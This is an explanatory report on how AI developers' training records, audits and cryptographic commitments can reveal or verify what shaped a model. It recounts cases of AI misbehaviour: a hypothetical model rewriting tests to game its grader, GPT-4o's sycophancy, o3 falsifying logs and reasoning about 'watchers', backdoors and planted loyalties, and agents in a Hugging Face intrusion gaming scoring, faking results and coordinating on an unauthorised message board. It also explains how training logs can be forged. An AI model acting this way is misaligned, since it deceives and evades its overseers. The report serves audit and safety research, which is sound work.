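The record should have an entry for each restart, giving the reason for stopping, the checkpoint from which the run resumed and anything that changed in between. A restart may follow a broken chip or an unwelcome result, and it can come after release. In a December 2025 update to *Olmo 3*, its announcement of a family of open models, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reported that it had resumed a reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1. Without an entry for that restart, a user might think Olmo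 3.1 was trained separately.

Approvals show who decided to go ahead and on what evidence. Ojewale and colleagues want staff to record them in the same log as technical events, along with waivers (permissions to depart from a rule) and attestations (formal statements that something is true). Each entry gives the person responsible, the reasons, the model it covers and any conditions. Waivers are probably the most revealing, because whoever signs one has to write down both the rule and the reason for departing from it.

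For an incident, the log should include when somebody noticed the problem, who assessed it, what they looked at and what they did about it. The Boeing test pilot's ten-second response, for example, should have produced such an entry, with a named person responsible for closing it.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest checking the whole record by comparing the computing time a company has declared with the time its machines have logged. If the listed runs account for 80,000 chip-hours and the machines logged 100,000, somebody has to explain the other 20,000. Failed jobs and idle chips may account for the difference, but it could also come from a run that nobody wrote up. Their list also includes interviews, meetings and email threads. These could help fill gaps in the formal record, since people often settle things in conversation and write down only the outcome.

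### One change of grader

In a hypothetical example, a company is training a model to repair faulty programs. Its grader runs a set of tests on each repaired program and gives a full score if they all pass. After 4,000 steps, an engineer notices that the model sometimes rewrites the tests instead of repairing the program.

In the format that Ojewale and colleagues propose, every event has an identifier, a time, a person or program responsible for it, an event type, and fields for the model, dataset and deployment concerned. A free-form field holds the details, and further fields make later tampering easier to detect. The change of grader might leave these entries:

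| Time | Event type | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:10 | IncidentOpened | An engineer finds rewritten tests in answers with full scores from grader 3, and links the answers and the checkpoint |
| Mon 09:25 | FineTuneEnd | The run stops at step 4,000 |
| Mon 16:40 | ArtifactRegistered | Grader 4 restores the original tests and gives zero to any answer that changed them |
| Tue 11:00 | Evaluation | On 1,000 saved answers, grader 3 passes 620 and grader 4 passes 560; of the 60 that differ, reviewers judge 52 to be cheating and 8 honest |
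| Tue 15:00 | RiskWaiver | The head of training allows the run to continue from step 4,000 instead of 2,500, to save nearly three days; condition: a new test at step 5,000 |
| Tue 15:05 | Approval | The same manager approves grader 4, despite the 8 honest answers it rejects |
| Tue 15:30 | FineTuneStart | The run resumes with grader 4 and a new code version |
| Thu 10:00 | CheckpointSaved | Step 5,000 |
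| Thu 14:20 | Evaluation | On 500 tasks that offer a chance to cheat, the model rewrites tests in 3, compared with 41 at step 4,000 |
| Thu 15:00 | IncidentResolved | The engineer closes the incident and links the new results |

The company might state in a model card that its grader gives no credit for altered tests. This would be true of grader 4, but the released model would also have been trained for 4,000 steps with a grader that sometimes rewarded cheating. The waiver shows that the company could have gone back further and chose not to. An auditor would know to test for other kinds of cheating the model might have learned in those steps. The auditor might also decide that, for the intended use, 3 failures in 500 were too many to close the incident.

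Ojewale and colleagues want logs to cover reward models, but they name no event type for a change of grader and no standard field for the grader itself. The company in the example works around this by registering grader 4 as an artifact. If the grader were only a few lines of code, the change might be recorded only as a new code version, one among hundreds. A dedicated event type would be easy to add, since the format allows extra fields and rules for particular sectors.

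Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that a log can show the order of events but not what caused them. Cheating fell from 41 cases to 3 after the change, perhaps because of grader 4 or something else in the next 1,000 steps. To find out, the company could return to the checkpoint at step 4,000 and train for another 1,000 steps with grader 3. This is possible only if it has kept the checkpoint, the order of the tasks and the old grader.

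### Three open records

A developer can release a model's weights without releasing its development history. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A few projects have released much more.

Meta's OPT-175B, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, is an early example. When Meta announced it in May 2022, the company also published the logbook its engineers had kept during training. The run took about two months, and hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, according to the accompanying paper. When the loss went out of control, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Meta also published its code, a datasheet and a model card, and offered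 the full model to researchers on request.

The OPT-175B release described the sources of the training data but did not include the assembled dataset. The logbook deals mostly with hardware failures and unstable training, so readers can see how a small team kept the run going, but not how the model came to respond to people as it did. There was also no reinforcement learning to document, because OPT-175B was only pretrained.

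Ai2 has published much more about its OLMo models. It uses the term "model flow" for every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency that goes into a model. *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, announces the latest release in the family, five small models with their training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. For most of the training, Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. According to the *Olmicro* download page, the release also includes the full training state, so researchers can continue a run from the middle or take it in a new direction. Ai2 is also releasing its logs and a set of shorter experiments with different designs.

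The five models are base models, which have not been through post-training, so again there are no graders to inspect. Ai2's descriptions of the release also don't mention approvals, waivers or internal discussions. Even careful records contain errors and gaps. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the main published version of an older model, OLMo 2 13B, matches two other files, one labelled as a pretraining checkpoint after 1,871 billion tokens and the other as a mid-training checkpoint after 34 billion. At least one label must be wrong, and a researcher who compared the two files to measure the effect of mid-training would find no effect. For one of the Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning, *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) could establish only that the released version came from somewhere after step 1,900, because the exact step was undocumented. These problems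 are small, and outsiders found them because Ai2 had published so much else.

Marin promises to share its code, data, experiments and mistakes in real time, and it keeps a public discussion thread for each experiment. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* links many of these threads to the measurements and a short conclusion.

Such records are sometimes unflattering. In its retrospective on an 8-billion-weight model, Marin says that nobody planned the phases of training in advance and that the team began the last one because time was running low. During a later run, for a 32-billion-weight model, the loss kept jumping until the team changed part of the model's design. Marin's public report describes both the fix and the disagreement among outsiders, some of whom declared the model doomed while others thought it would be fine. A summary written at the end might have left out that disagreement.

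The team also published its predictions for its largest run, the 535-billion-weight model. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says that the architecture, data and predicted loss were online, with live dashboards, and that an earlier model had finished within 1 per cent of its predicted loss. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), from Open Athena, the non-profit behind the project, adds a public forecast of the model's score on a standard benchmark. A forecast like this makes it harder for a team to claim afterwards that it expected whatever happened, though it can't prove that a model is safe.

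Marin has also documented post-training. For Snowball, a model released in October 2026, the team tracked more than 100 post-trained versions, each with its data, code, experiments and design decisions. Feuer's map of the released version's ancestry contains 14 models. Most of the checkpoints got worse on at least some tests even as overall results improved, and a table of final scores would not show those declines.

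Marin's record has different gaps. Its list of experiments is partly automatic and partly hand-picked, and includes only those with at least one run or report. Other material is spread across discussion threads, dashboards and a chat server, so an outsider can't easily tell whether anything is missing. The 535-billion-weight model finished pretraining only on 5 November 2026, and the record of that run covers none of the post-training that would shape how it behaves toward users. Marin is also a research laboratory with about ten full-time staff. A company with thousands of employees and a product to launch would have many more approvals, waivers and incidents to record, and stronger reasons to keep them private.

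## What have such records revealed, and what have they missed?

Researchers can measure the value of development records by planting a fault in a model, giving some investigators the records and others only the model, and comparing how often each group finds the fault. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an early version of this test in March 2025. Some teams trained models to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams tried to uncover it with different kinds of access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that techniques for looking inside the model could recover the objective, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Later experiments isolated the effect of having the training data.

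### Finding a fault that somebody planted

Some AI companies let customers train the company's models further on their own data, which a malicious customer can do to remove a model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an AI auditor to catch such customers. To test it, they trained 13 models, eight with known attacks and five on harmless data. With each set of tools, the auditor investigated every model 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of attacks it caught when the score threshold allowed false alarms in at most 1 or 5 per cent of the audits of harmless models.

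| What the auditor could use | Caught, 1% false alarms | Caught, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and retrained models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Questions, training data and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
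| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

One odd audit can sharply lower a result in the 1 per cent column, because there were only 100 audits of harmless models and the limit allows a single false alarm. With every tool except the ability to run code, the auditor caught 4.2 per cent of attacks under the 1 per cent limit and 59.5 per cent under the 5 per cent limit. In the 5 per cent column, which is a better guide, the auditor caught about six times as many attacks by reading the data as by questioning the models.

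Questioning did badly because many of these attacks appear only when the user does something specific. One dataset, for example, taught a model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The retrained model looked fairly safe in plain English, so more plain-English tests would not have helped. The auditor read three training examples, worked out the cipher and used it to send a harmful request to both the original model and the retrained one. The original gave a confused reply, and the retrained model answered the request.

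Ordinary content filters, which check examples one at a time, had passed all the attack datasets. Detection also depended on how thoroughly the auditor examined the data. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, a single audit with questions and training data caught 5.6 per cent of attacks. With the same access, detection rose to 49.4 per cent when the auditor investigated ten times and another copy of it reviewed the ten reports.

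Lamerton and Roger planted a narrower loyalty. They trained models of three sizes to side with one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that could benefit that politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of conversations designed to trigger it. They then questioned the models in five ways, collecting 30 answers for each method and model. None of the answers revealed the loyalty, even when the questioner knew that the model might have a secret loyalty and what activated it, but when the questioner knew the politician's name and not what activated the loyalty, the highest detection rate was 17 per cent.

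Another AI model then read 100 randomly chosen training conversations and rated how worrying each one was. Where 12.5 per cent of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted. Where the share was about 3 per cent, one of the three with the top rating was planted. A random hundred would contain about twelve planted conversations in the first case and three in the second, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them, though finding one is enough to start an investigation. The planted conversations were also fairly easy to spot because they openly encouraged extreme acts, and Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler data might get past such a monitor.

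Without the training data, an auditor's chance of finding a fault depends heavily on how the fault got into the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and taught them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses after each attempt. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat and 58 per cent with the best extra tool, which used a second model to produce many varied prompts. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped modestly on models trained on example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also had stronger training against confessing.

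A failed search can therefore be either reassuring or nearly worthless, and to tell which, the auditor needs to know how the developer trained the model. Outside evaluators often don't know this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise with models that deliberately underperform, withheld the training data and methods from the auditors to imitate how outsiders test an untrusted model.

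An important limit of all these experiments is that researchers introduced each fault deliberately, usually in a single late stage of training, so it had one cause and the evidence was in one place. Unintended faults can come from several changes at once, or from a tiny part of the pretraining data.

### Surprises that developers traced

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

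OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a model became too flattering. Staff had tested several changes separately, found that each looked beneficial, and combined them. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that the user ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

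In the testing record, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but managers relied on the evaluation and user-trial results and released the update.

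An outsider who had seen these records on 23 April would have had good reason to ask for a test for flattery. But they would also have seen strong scores and several other changes to worry about, and might well have approved the release. Even afterwards, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which of them was responsible. The company could have tested this by training the model again without the new signal, but it doesn't mention such an experiment in its account.

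Anthropic had firmer evidence for its explanation of odd behaviour in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4. The model sometimes referred to a made-up chicken company, Jones Foods, and to instructions to play down animal welfare that nobody had given it. Anthropic's researchers recognised both from their earlier experiments, in which they had told a model a fictional story about its training. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic traces the behaviour to about 150,000 published transcripts of those experiments in the pretraining data. The transcripts lacked the instructions that explained the fiction, so the model had learned to supply the missing parts itself.

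The name of an invented company almost uniquely identifies its source, so it is much better evidence than a general change of tone. Small follow-up experiments suggested that the transcripts were very unlikely to have influenced the model more broadly. Additional training removed most, but not all, of the behaviour. Anthropic could also no longer rely on tests based on those experiments for this model.

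The same system card describes a problem caused partly by missing data. Some snapshots of the model followed harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) in almost every case. Staff investigated and found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. Anthropic doesn't think the omission was the sole cause, and it needed several other measures to solve the problem. An auditor could have spotted the omission only by comparing the data Anthropic used with the data it had meant to use.

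Checkpoints can help to date a change when no single dataset explains it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, written with Apollo Research and published in March 2026, examines successive checkpoints of o3 from a phase of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its abilities. Over that phase, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The training included no alignment tests and came before any safety training, so neither could have caused the rise.

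The researchers also ruled out that the model mentioned tests more often just because its reasoning had grown longer. In one environment, its reasoning stayed about the same length while these mentions became more common. They noticed that o3 had started using words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be judging it. These terms were hard to spot, and it took a lot of reading to establish that their meaning had shifted between checkpoints. Someone with only the finished model could easily have taken them for noise.

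Knowing when a change happened doesn't explain why it happened, however. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the late checkpoint did so in 95.2 per cent of cases and the released o3 in 0.7 per cent. Remarks about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent over the same period. In March OpenAI could not yet tell whether the later training had taught o3 to behave well for good reasons or to leave such thoughts unstated.

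Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to get at the cause by changing what checkpoints believe. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of code while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is a simple difference:

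grader gap = (how often the model uses the style when graders want it) − (how often it uses the style when leadership wants it)

A model that ignores both has a gap near zero, and a model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. The gap tended to grow over o3's reinforcement learning, while similar gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed small. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed graders wanted. To check the method, the researchers applied it to an open model trained in how to cheat its graders. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model showed a much smaller increase, which is consistent with it having learned less of the cheating.

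This is stronger evidence than a count of suspicious remarks because it shows that the beliefs changed what the model did. An outsider could repeat it only with the intermediate checkpoints and permission to train them.

### An investigation from logs

The most detailed outside use of a developer's records so far followed the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they received about 1,300 transcripts of individual AI agents at work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorised message board the agents had used to communicate, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers at some length.

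The records showed that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. All or nearly all of them had started on a cybersecurity test whose creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. The investigators concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

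Hugging Face's own logs could hardly have shown that motive. The agents' reasoning also showed that they expected a grader to check their transcripts for cheating, so many of them worked on ways to falsify the transcripts. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained results that agents had faked. All the examples METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out having missed more skilful fakes. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

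Who chose the records also mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts picked by a simple rule meant to catch every agent that had used the board. METR revised its report considerably.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators could not read them all. They gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Their mistakes included overlooking a large amount of data and inventing some differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6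 Sol had lied to it, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

OpenAI and METR had agreed that the investigation would not cover the larger question of why training had produced a model that would do this. They also excluded the earlier use of unauthorised message boards during training and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some settings, which might explain why they followed instructions from strangers on the board. The investigators could not pursue this, and they could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Logs of what the agents did and thought were enough to reconstruct the incident, but the investigators would have needed the training record to test the suggestion about collaboration.

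### When the data looks harmless

Even a complete set of training data may not help if nobody can see what is wrong with it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes data unrelated to that trait, and a "student" model trained on the data acquires the trait. In the best-known example, the data consisted only of numbers. The AI auditor built by Egler and colleagues did worse on an attack of this kind than on any other. When it did catch the attack, it was often because it had wrongly judged the wording of the prompts to be suspicious.

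The original result was somewhat reassuring because the effect almost vanished when teacher and student came from different model families. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, then produced a version that crosses between families. Their teacher models favoured a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and wrote short answers to ordinary questions. The researchers deleted every answer in which a search for telltale words or an AI judge found a trace of the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still tended to name the subject as their favourite.

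Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning or screening the data, and none reliably stopped the effect. In one, they had another model paraphrase every answer. In another, they told an AI judge exactly how the method worked and which subject to look for. They also trained a classifier on the tampered data, and it sorted new examples into five groups with about 30 per cent accuracy, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected that something had happened, but they did worse when the preference appeared only after a password.

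Here, a thorough training record might be more useful than the data, because the problem was visible in the teacher's instructions but not in its answers. If a developer had produced such answers in-house and kept the prompts, an auditor could read them. A saboteur would leave the prompts out, and a developer that bought the data from a broker may never have had them. Even then, an auditor could use an entry for the data's origin to see which part of the dataset came from a source that nobody could vouch for.

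The data may also be easier to read in bulk than one example at a time. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, used a program that turns any text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question in a dataset they took the numbers for the suspicious answer, subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences:

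signature = (1/N) × Σ (suspicious answer − clean answer)

Random variation hides a slight slant in any single answer. If the variations are independent, averaging N answers shrinks them by a factor of √N, so averaging 10,000 answers makes them 100 times smaller while the slant stays the same size. Jürß and Liò then looked for the 20 words closest to the signature. When they could compare against a clean copy of the teacher, those words included one related to the hidden subject in 97 per cent of cases and wrongly pointed to a given other subject in 7 per cent. When they did not know the teacher, the figures were 57 and 11 per cent.

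These results are encouraging for a method that needs few resources, but the conditions were favourable. The teacher wrote all the answers in each dataset, and each dataset had only one slant. The words often indicated the general area, such as religion, rather than the exact subject, such as Catholicism. They also can't show whether the answers are slanted for or against the subject.

Pretraining data is also hard to audit because there is so much of it. In October 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported that around 250 planted documents could be enough to give a model with up to 13 billion weights a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. The number needed did not depend on the amount of training data. If those 250 documents were in a collection of 100 million, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one of them. A 95 per cent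 chance would require reading about 1.2 million. An auditor can use a program to search the whole collection, but needs some idea of what to look for.

An auditor can see exactly what is in the training data and still be wrong about its effect. Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code could give malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Egler and colleagues included such a model among their attacks. Their harmless models included one trained on insecure code written for teaching, which does not have this broader effect. The code in both datasets is insecure, so an auditor who noted only this would make the same forecast for both models and be wrong about one of them.

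Training on harmless data can also make a model less safe. Another of the harmless datasets taught a model Kashmiri, and afterwards the model occasionally failed to refuse dangerous requests.

### Explaining and predicting

There is fairly good evidence that records can help explain a surprise afterwards. Investigators start with the symptom, which greatly narrows the search. OpenAI's staff could trace the model's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal because they knew what to look for. It seems unlikely that anyone reading the same reward signal before training would have predicted that encouraging a nerdy style would fill the answers with gremlins.

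The published explanations probably make the records look more useful than they are, because a company has more reason to publish when it finds the cause of an odd habit than when it searches and finds nothing. Nobody outside the companies knows how many surprises remain unexplained. Most of the explanations also come from the company that built the model. They vary in certainty, from Anthropic's account of the invented chicken company, which leaves little room for doubt, to OpenAI's cautious account of the flattery.

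The auditing experiments come closer to prediction, because the auditors worked before the model's release. But they were looking for harm in models where harm was likely (eight of the 13 in Egler and colleagues' set), and the models already existed, so the auditors could test any suspicion immediately. Their success is good evidence that access to records improves the search for a fault, but not that someone could use the records to predict a model's faults before it is trained.

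The evidence that such records help predict a model's behaviour is thin and mostly discouraging. OpenAI had complete access to its own records before the GPT-4o update and still misjudged it. Draganov and colleagues trained three further models on data slanted towards Ronald Reagan. The first named Reagan as its favourite in 96 per cent of answers, the second in 74 per cent and the third in only 6 per cent. When the data was slanted towards Catholicism instead, the first model scored 12 per cent and the third 38 per cent. So even someone who knew what was hidden in the data could not have predicted how strongly a given model would respond.

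Some things can be predicted, as Marin did with its model's loss, but loss reveals very little about how a model will treat people. Explanations of past problems can also support modest warnings. Since the flattery episode, developers have had an obvious reason to test for flattery when a reward is based on users' ratings, and OpenAI decided to add such tests to its release process. Anthropic now puts markers in the transcripts it publishes so that developers can keep them out of future training data. These precautions don't require predicting exactly what a model will do, but they work only for kinds of trouble that have happened before.

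In a fair test of prediction, analysts would receive a training record before anyone had used the model and write down their forecasts. The testers would then count both the forecasts that came true and the surprises that nobody had forecast. None of the experiments described here did this. Mengru Wang and colleagues have made a start with a method meant to predict unintended biases before training. As Jürß and Liò describe it, the method computes the average internal activity that a candidate dataset produces, adds it to a running model that has not been trained on that dataset, and checks how the model's behaviour changes.

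## How could outsiders know that the records are true?

METR investigated the intrusion into Hugging Face using transcripts that OpenAI had selected and copied, and it had no particular reason to suspect forgery. A regulator dealing with a less cooperative company might suspect it, as might a government dealing with a rival. Neither could rely on a development record without some way to check it.

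A company that hands over such a record is claiming that nobody has altered it, that it describes the run that produced this model, and that it leaves out nothing relevant. After an accident, the hypothetical company that replaced its faulty grader at step 4,000 might delete the waiver that let training continue. It might supply a log from a different run, in which no grader rewarded cheating. Or it might supply the true log but withhold the results of a set of tests that the model failed. Cryptography protects very well against deleting the waiver, partly against substituting the log, and hardly at all against withholding the tests.

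### Showing that nobody changed a record

A cryptographic hash function turns any file, from a single word to a whole dataset, into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma changes about half the bits. As far as is publicly known, nobody can find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

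A company can therefore give an outsider the hash of a file today and the file itself in a year. The outsider then hashes the file and compares the result with the earlier hash. Cryptographers call the earlier hash a commitment, because the company can no longer swap the file. The hash normally reveals nothing about the contents, but the outsider may be able to guess a short entry. If an entry can only be "approved" or "refused", the outsider can hash both words and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the entry before hashing it, and discloses the number later.

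Separate hashes would not show that an entry was missing. For a log, the company can include the previous hash in each new one, where H is the hash function:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

The latest hash now depends on every earlier entry and on their order. If somebody deletes Tuesday's waiver, every hash from Tuesday onwards changes.

The company could recalculate all those hashes in seconds, so somebody else has to hold a copy. It might send the latest hash every evening to a regulator, or to a timestamping service that signs it with the date. After that, it can't rewrite anything from before the last hash it sent without being found out. It could still keep two logs and send a different hash to each of two regulators, so it should publish the hashes where everyone can compare them.

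For a large dataset, the company can hash each document, then hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat the pairing until only one hash is left. With a million documents, it needs only about 20 hashes to show that a particular document belongs to the set, without revealing the others.

All this requires few resources, but it protects entries that were false from the start as well as true ones. Early commitments still make lying harder, because when staff make them, they don't know which version of events will suit them in a year.

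### Repeating part of the training

Outsiders can check directly whether a log belongs to a model by training again from the log and seeing whether they get the same weights. This takes as much computing power as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined.

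Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only parts of the run. They had a different dispute in mind, over who owns a stolen model. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps, together with the settings and the order of the data. A checker loads one checkpoint, trains it for k steps on the logged data, and measures how far the result is from the next saved checkpoint:

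distance (repeated weights, logged weights) < δ

The checker must allow some tolerance, δ, because two machines rarely produce identical weights. To save money, the checker repeats only the intervals in which the weights changed most. A thief who attaches invented checkpoints to stolen final weights will probably have to include a large jump somewhere. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log this way would take at least as much work as honest training, since it is harder to work backwards from the final weights than forwards from the start.

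Other researchers soon found a forgery that needs less computation. The forger places invented checkpoints along a line to the stolen weights, each less than δ from the next, then adjusts the training data until training on it barely changes the weights. A checker who repeats an interval therefore gets weights very close to both the starting checkpoint and the next one, and accepts the log.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack needed lax settings, such as letting the weights differ by 10 per cent after 100 steps. A checker could defeat it by using shorter intervals. But the group, which included most of the inventors of proof-of-learning, also produced forgeries that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computing. Some exploited the permitted difference in weights. The rule for choosing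 which intervals to check was another weakness, because a forger who knows it can steer the checker towards particular intervals. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version until researchers understand much better how deep learning arrives at its weights. They thought commitments made in advance were promising.

### Tying the data to the weights

A dishonest developer has already paid for training and wants to hide what the model was trained on, unlike a thief who forges a log to avoid that expense. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives a simple example in which a developer trains a model on privately scraped data, then on the declared data, and discloses only the second stage.

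Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud designed "proof-of-training-data" for this problem. The developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints, and the checker tests whether they belong together. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the documents in random order. A computer generates both from a starting number called a seed. In this scheme the developer must calculate the seed from the data:

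seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and r is a number the developer may choose, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. If the developer later replaces one document, the seed changes, and so do the starting weights and the entire order of the data. The checker can recalculate all of this. A developer therefore can't pass off a model it has trained in secret as a random starting point. It also can't easily invent documents that push the weights towards a chosen target, because it would have to choose them before knowing the weights.

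The scheme also uses a habit of language models, which for a while predict text they have just trained on slightly better than similar text they have never seen. For a document d, the measure is:

memorisation = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

If the log is accurate, this should jump at the first checkpoint after the interval that supposedly contained d, then slowly fade. The checker only has to run the model on a sample of documents, not train it. On a sample of 1 per cent of the data, the new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training.

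Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, over 18,000 training steps. The tests detected fake checkpoints inserted between two real ones. They also detected a log that joined two different runs, because the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized the data from before the join. The same memorization pattern appeared in other models with up to a billion weights and was clearer in the larger ones.

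Hidden additions were harder to find, because a checker can't test a model's memory of documents that nobody has disclosed. When the researchers added 50 per cent more text of the same kind to one interval, or 5 per cent more data in the form of computer code, the memory test missed both. But the weights changed suspiciously far in that interval, and repeating its training confirmed that something was wrong. A developer who added a modest amount of data to a few intervals, or who planted a backdoor, would escape detection.

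The scheme doesn't work for reinforcement learning either, because the model produces the data during training, so the developer can't commit to it beforehand. This gap is serious because OpenAI traced both the goblins and the flattery largely to reward signals.

### Why two machines disagree

The way computers round numbers helps people who forge training logs. A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it keeps three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 comes to 1.00, because rounding removes each small amount, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) comes to 1.01.

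Training consists largely of very long sums, which a graphics chip splits among thousands of parallel units. Different chips split the sums differently and produce slightly different answers. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so the weights drift apart, and an honest repeat of the run won't match exactly. The checker therefore has to set δ, the allowed difference, high enough for honest developers to pass but low enough to catch forgers.

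In 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* examined whether a developer could give the auditor extra information that removes these differences. Gensyn prevents them from arising. The company is building a market where anyone could rent out a machine, from a laptop to a data centre, so it needs a way to check work done by strangers. Gensyn's *Verde* describes RepOps, a library of "reproducible operators" that carry out each mathematical operation in a way that gives identical bits on different hardware.

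RepOps adds numbers in one fixed order on every machine, even where another order would be faster. It also removes smaller differences between chips. Some chips round once when they calculate a × b + c and others round twice, so the library imposes one convention. Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same. Its random numbers depend only on the seed and a position in a list, so they stay the same however a chip divides up the work.

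### A training run that strangers can repeat

In September 2026 Gensyn released a language model trained entirely with these operators. According to *OPEN-1B*, the model has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens. The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint from every 100 steps, and a hash of the data, the weights and the rest of the training state at every step. It also published a program for auditing the run that works on Nvidia graphics chips, Apple computers and ordinary processors.

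To check a step, an outsider loads the saved state and reconstructs the exact text that each of the 48 chips received. The outsider's computer then does the work of all 48 in turn, combines the results in the same order as the original cluster, and updates the weights. Finally, it hashes the new state and compares the result with the published hash. The two must match exactly, which leaves no margin of error for a forger to exploit. For a step between two checkpoints, the outsider presumably also has to repeat the steps since the earlier checkpoint.

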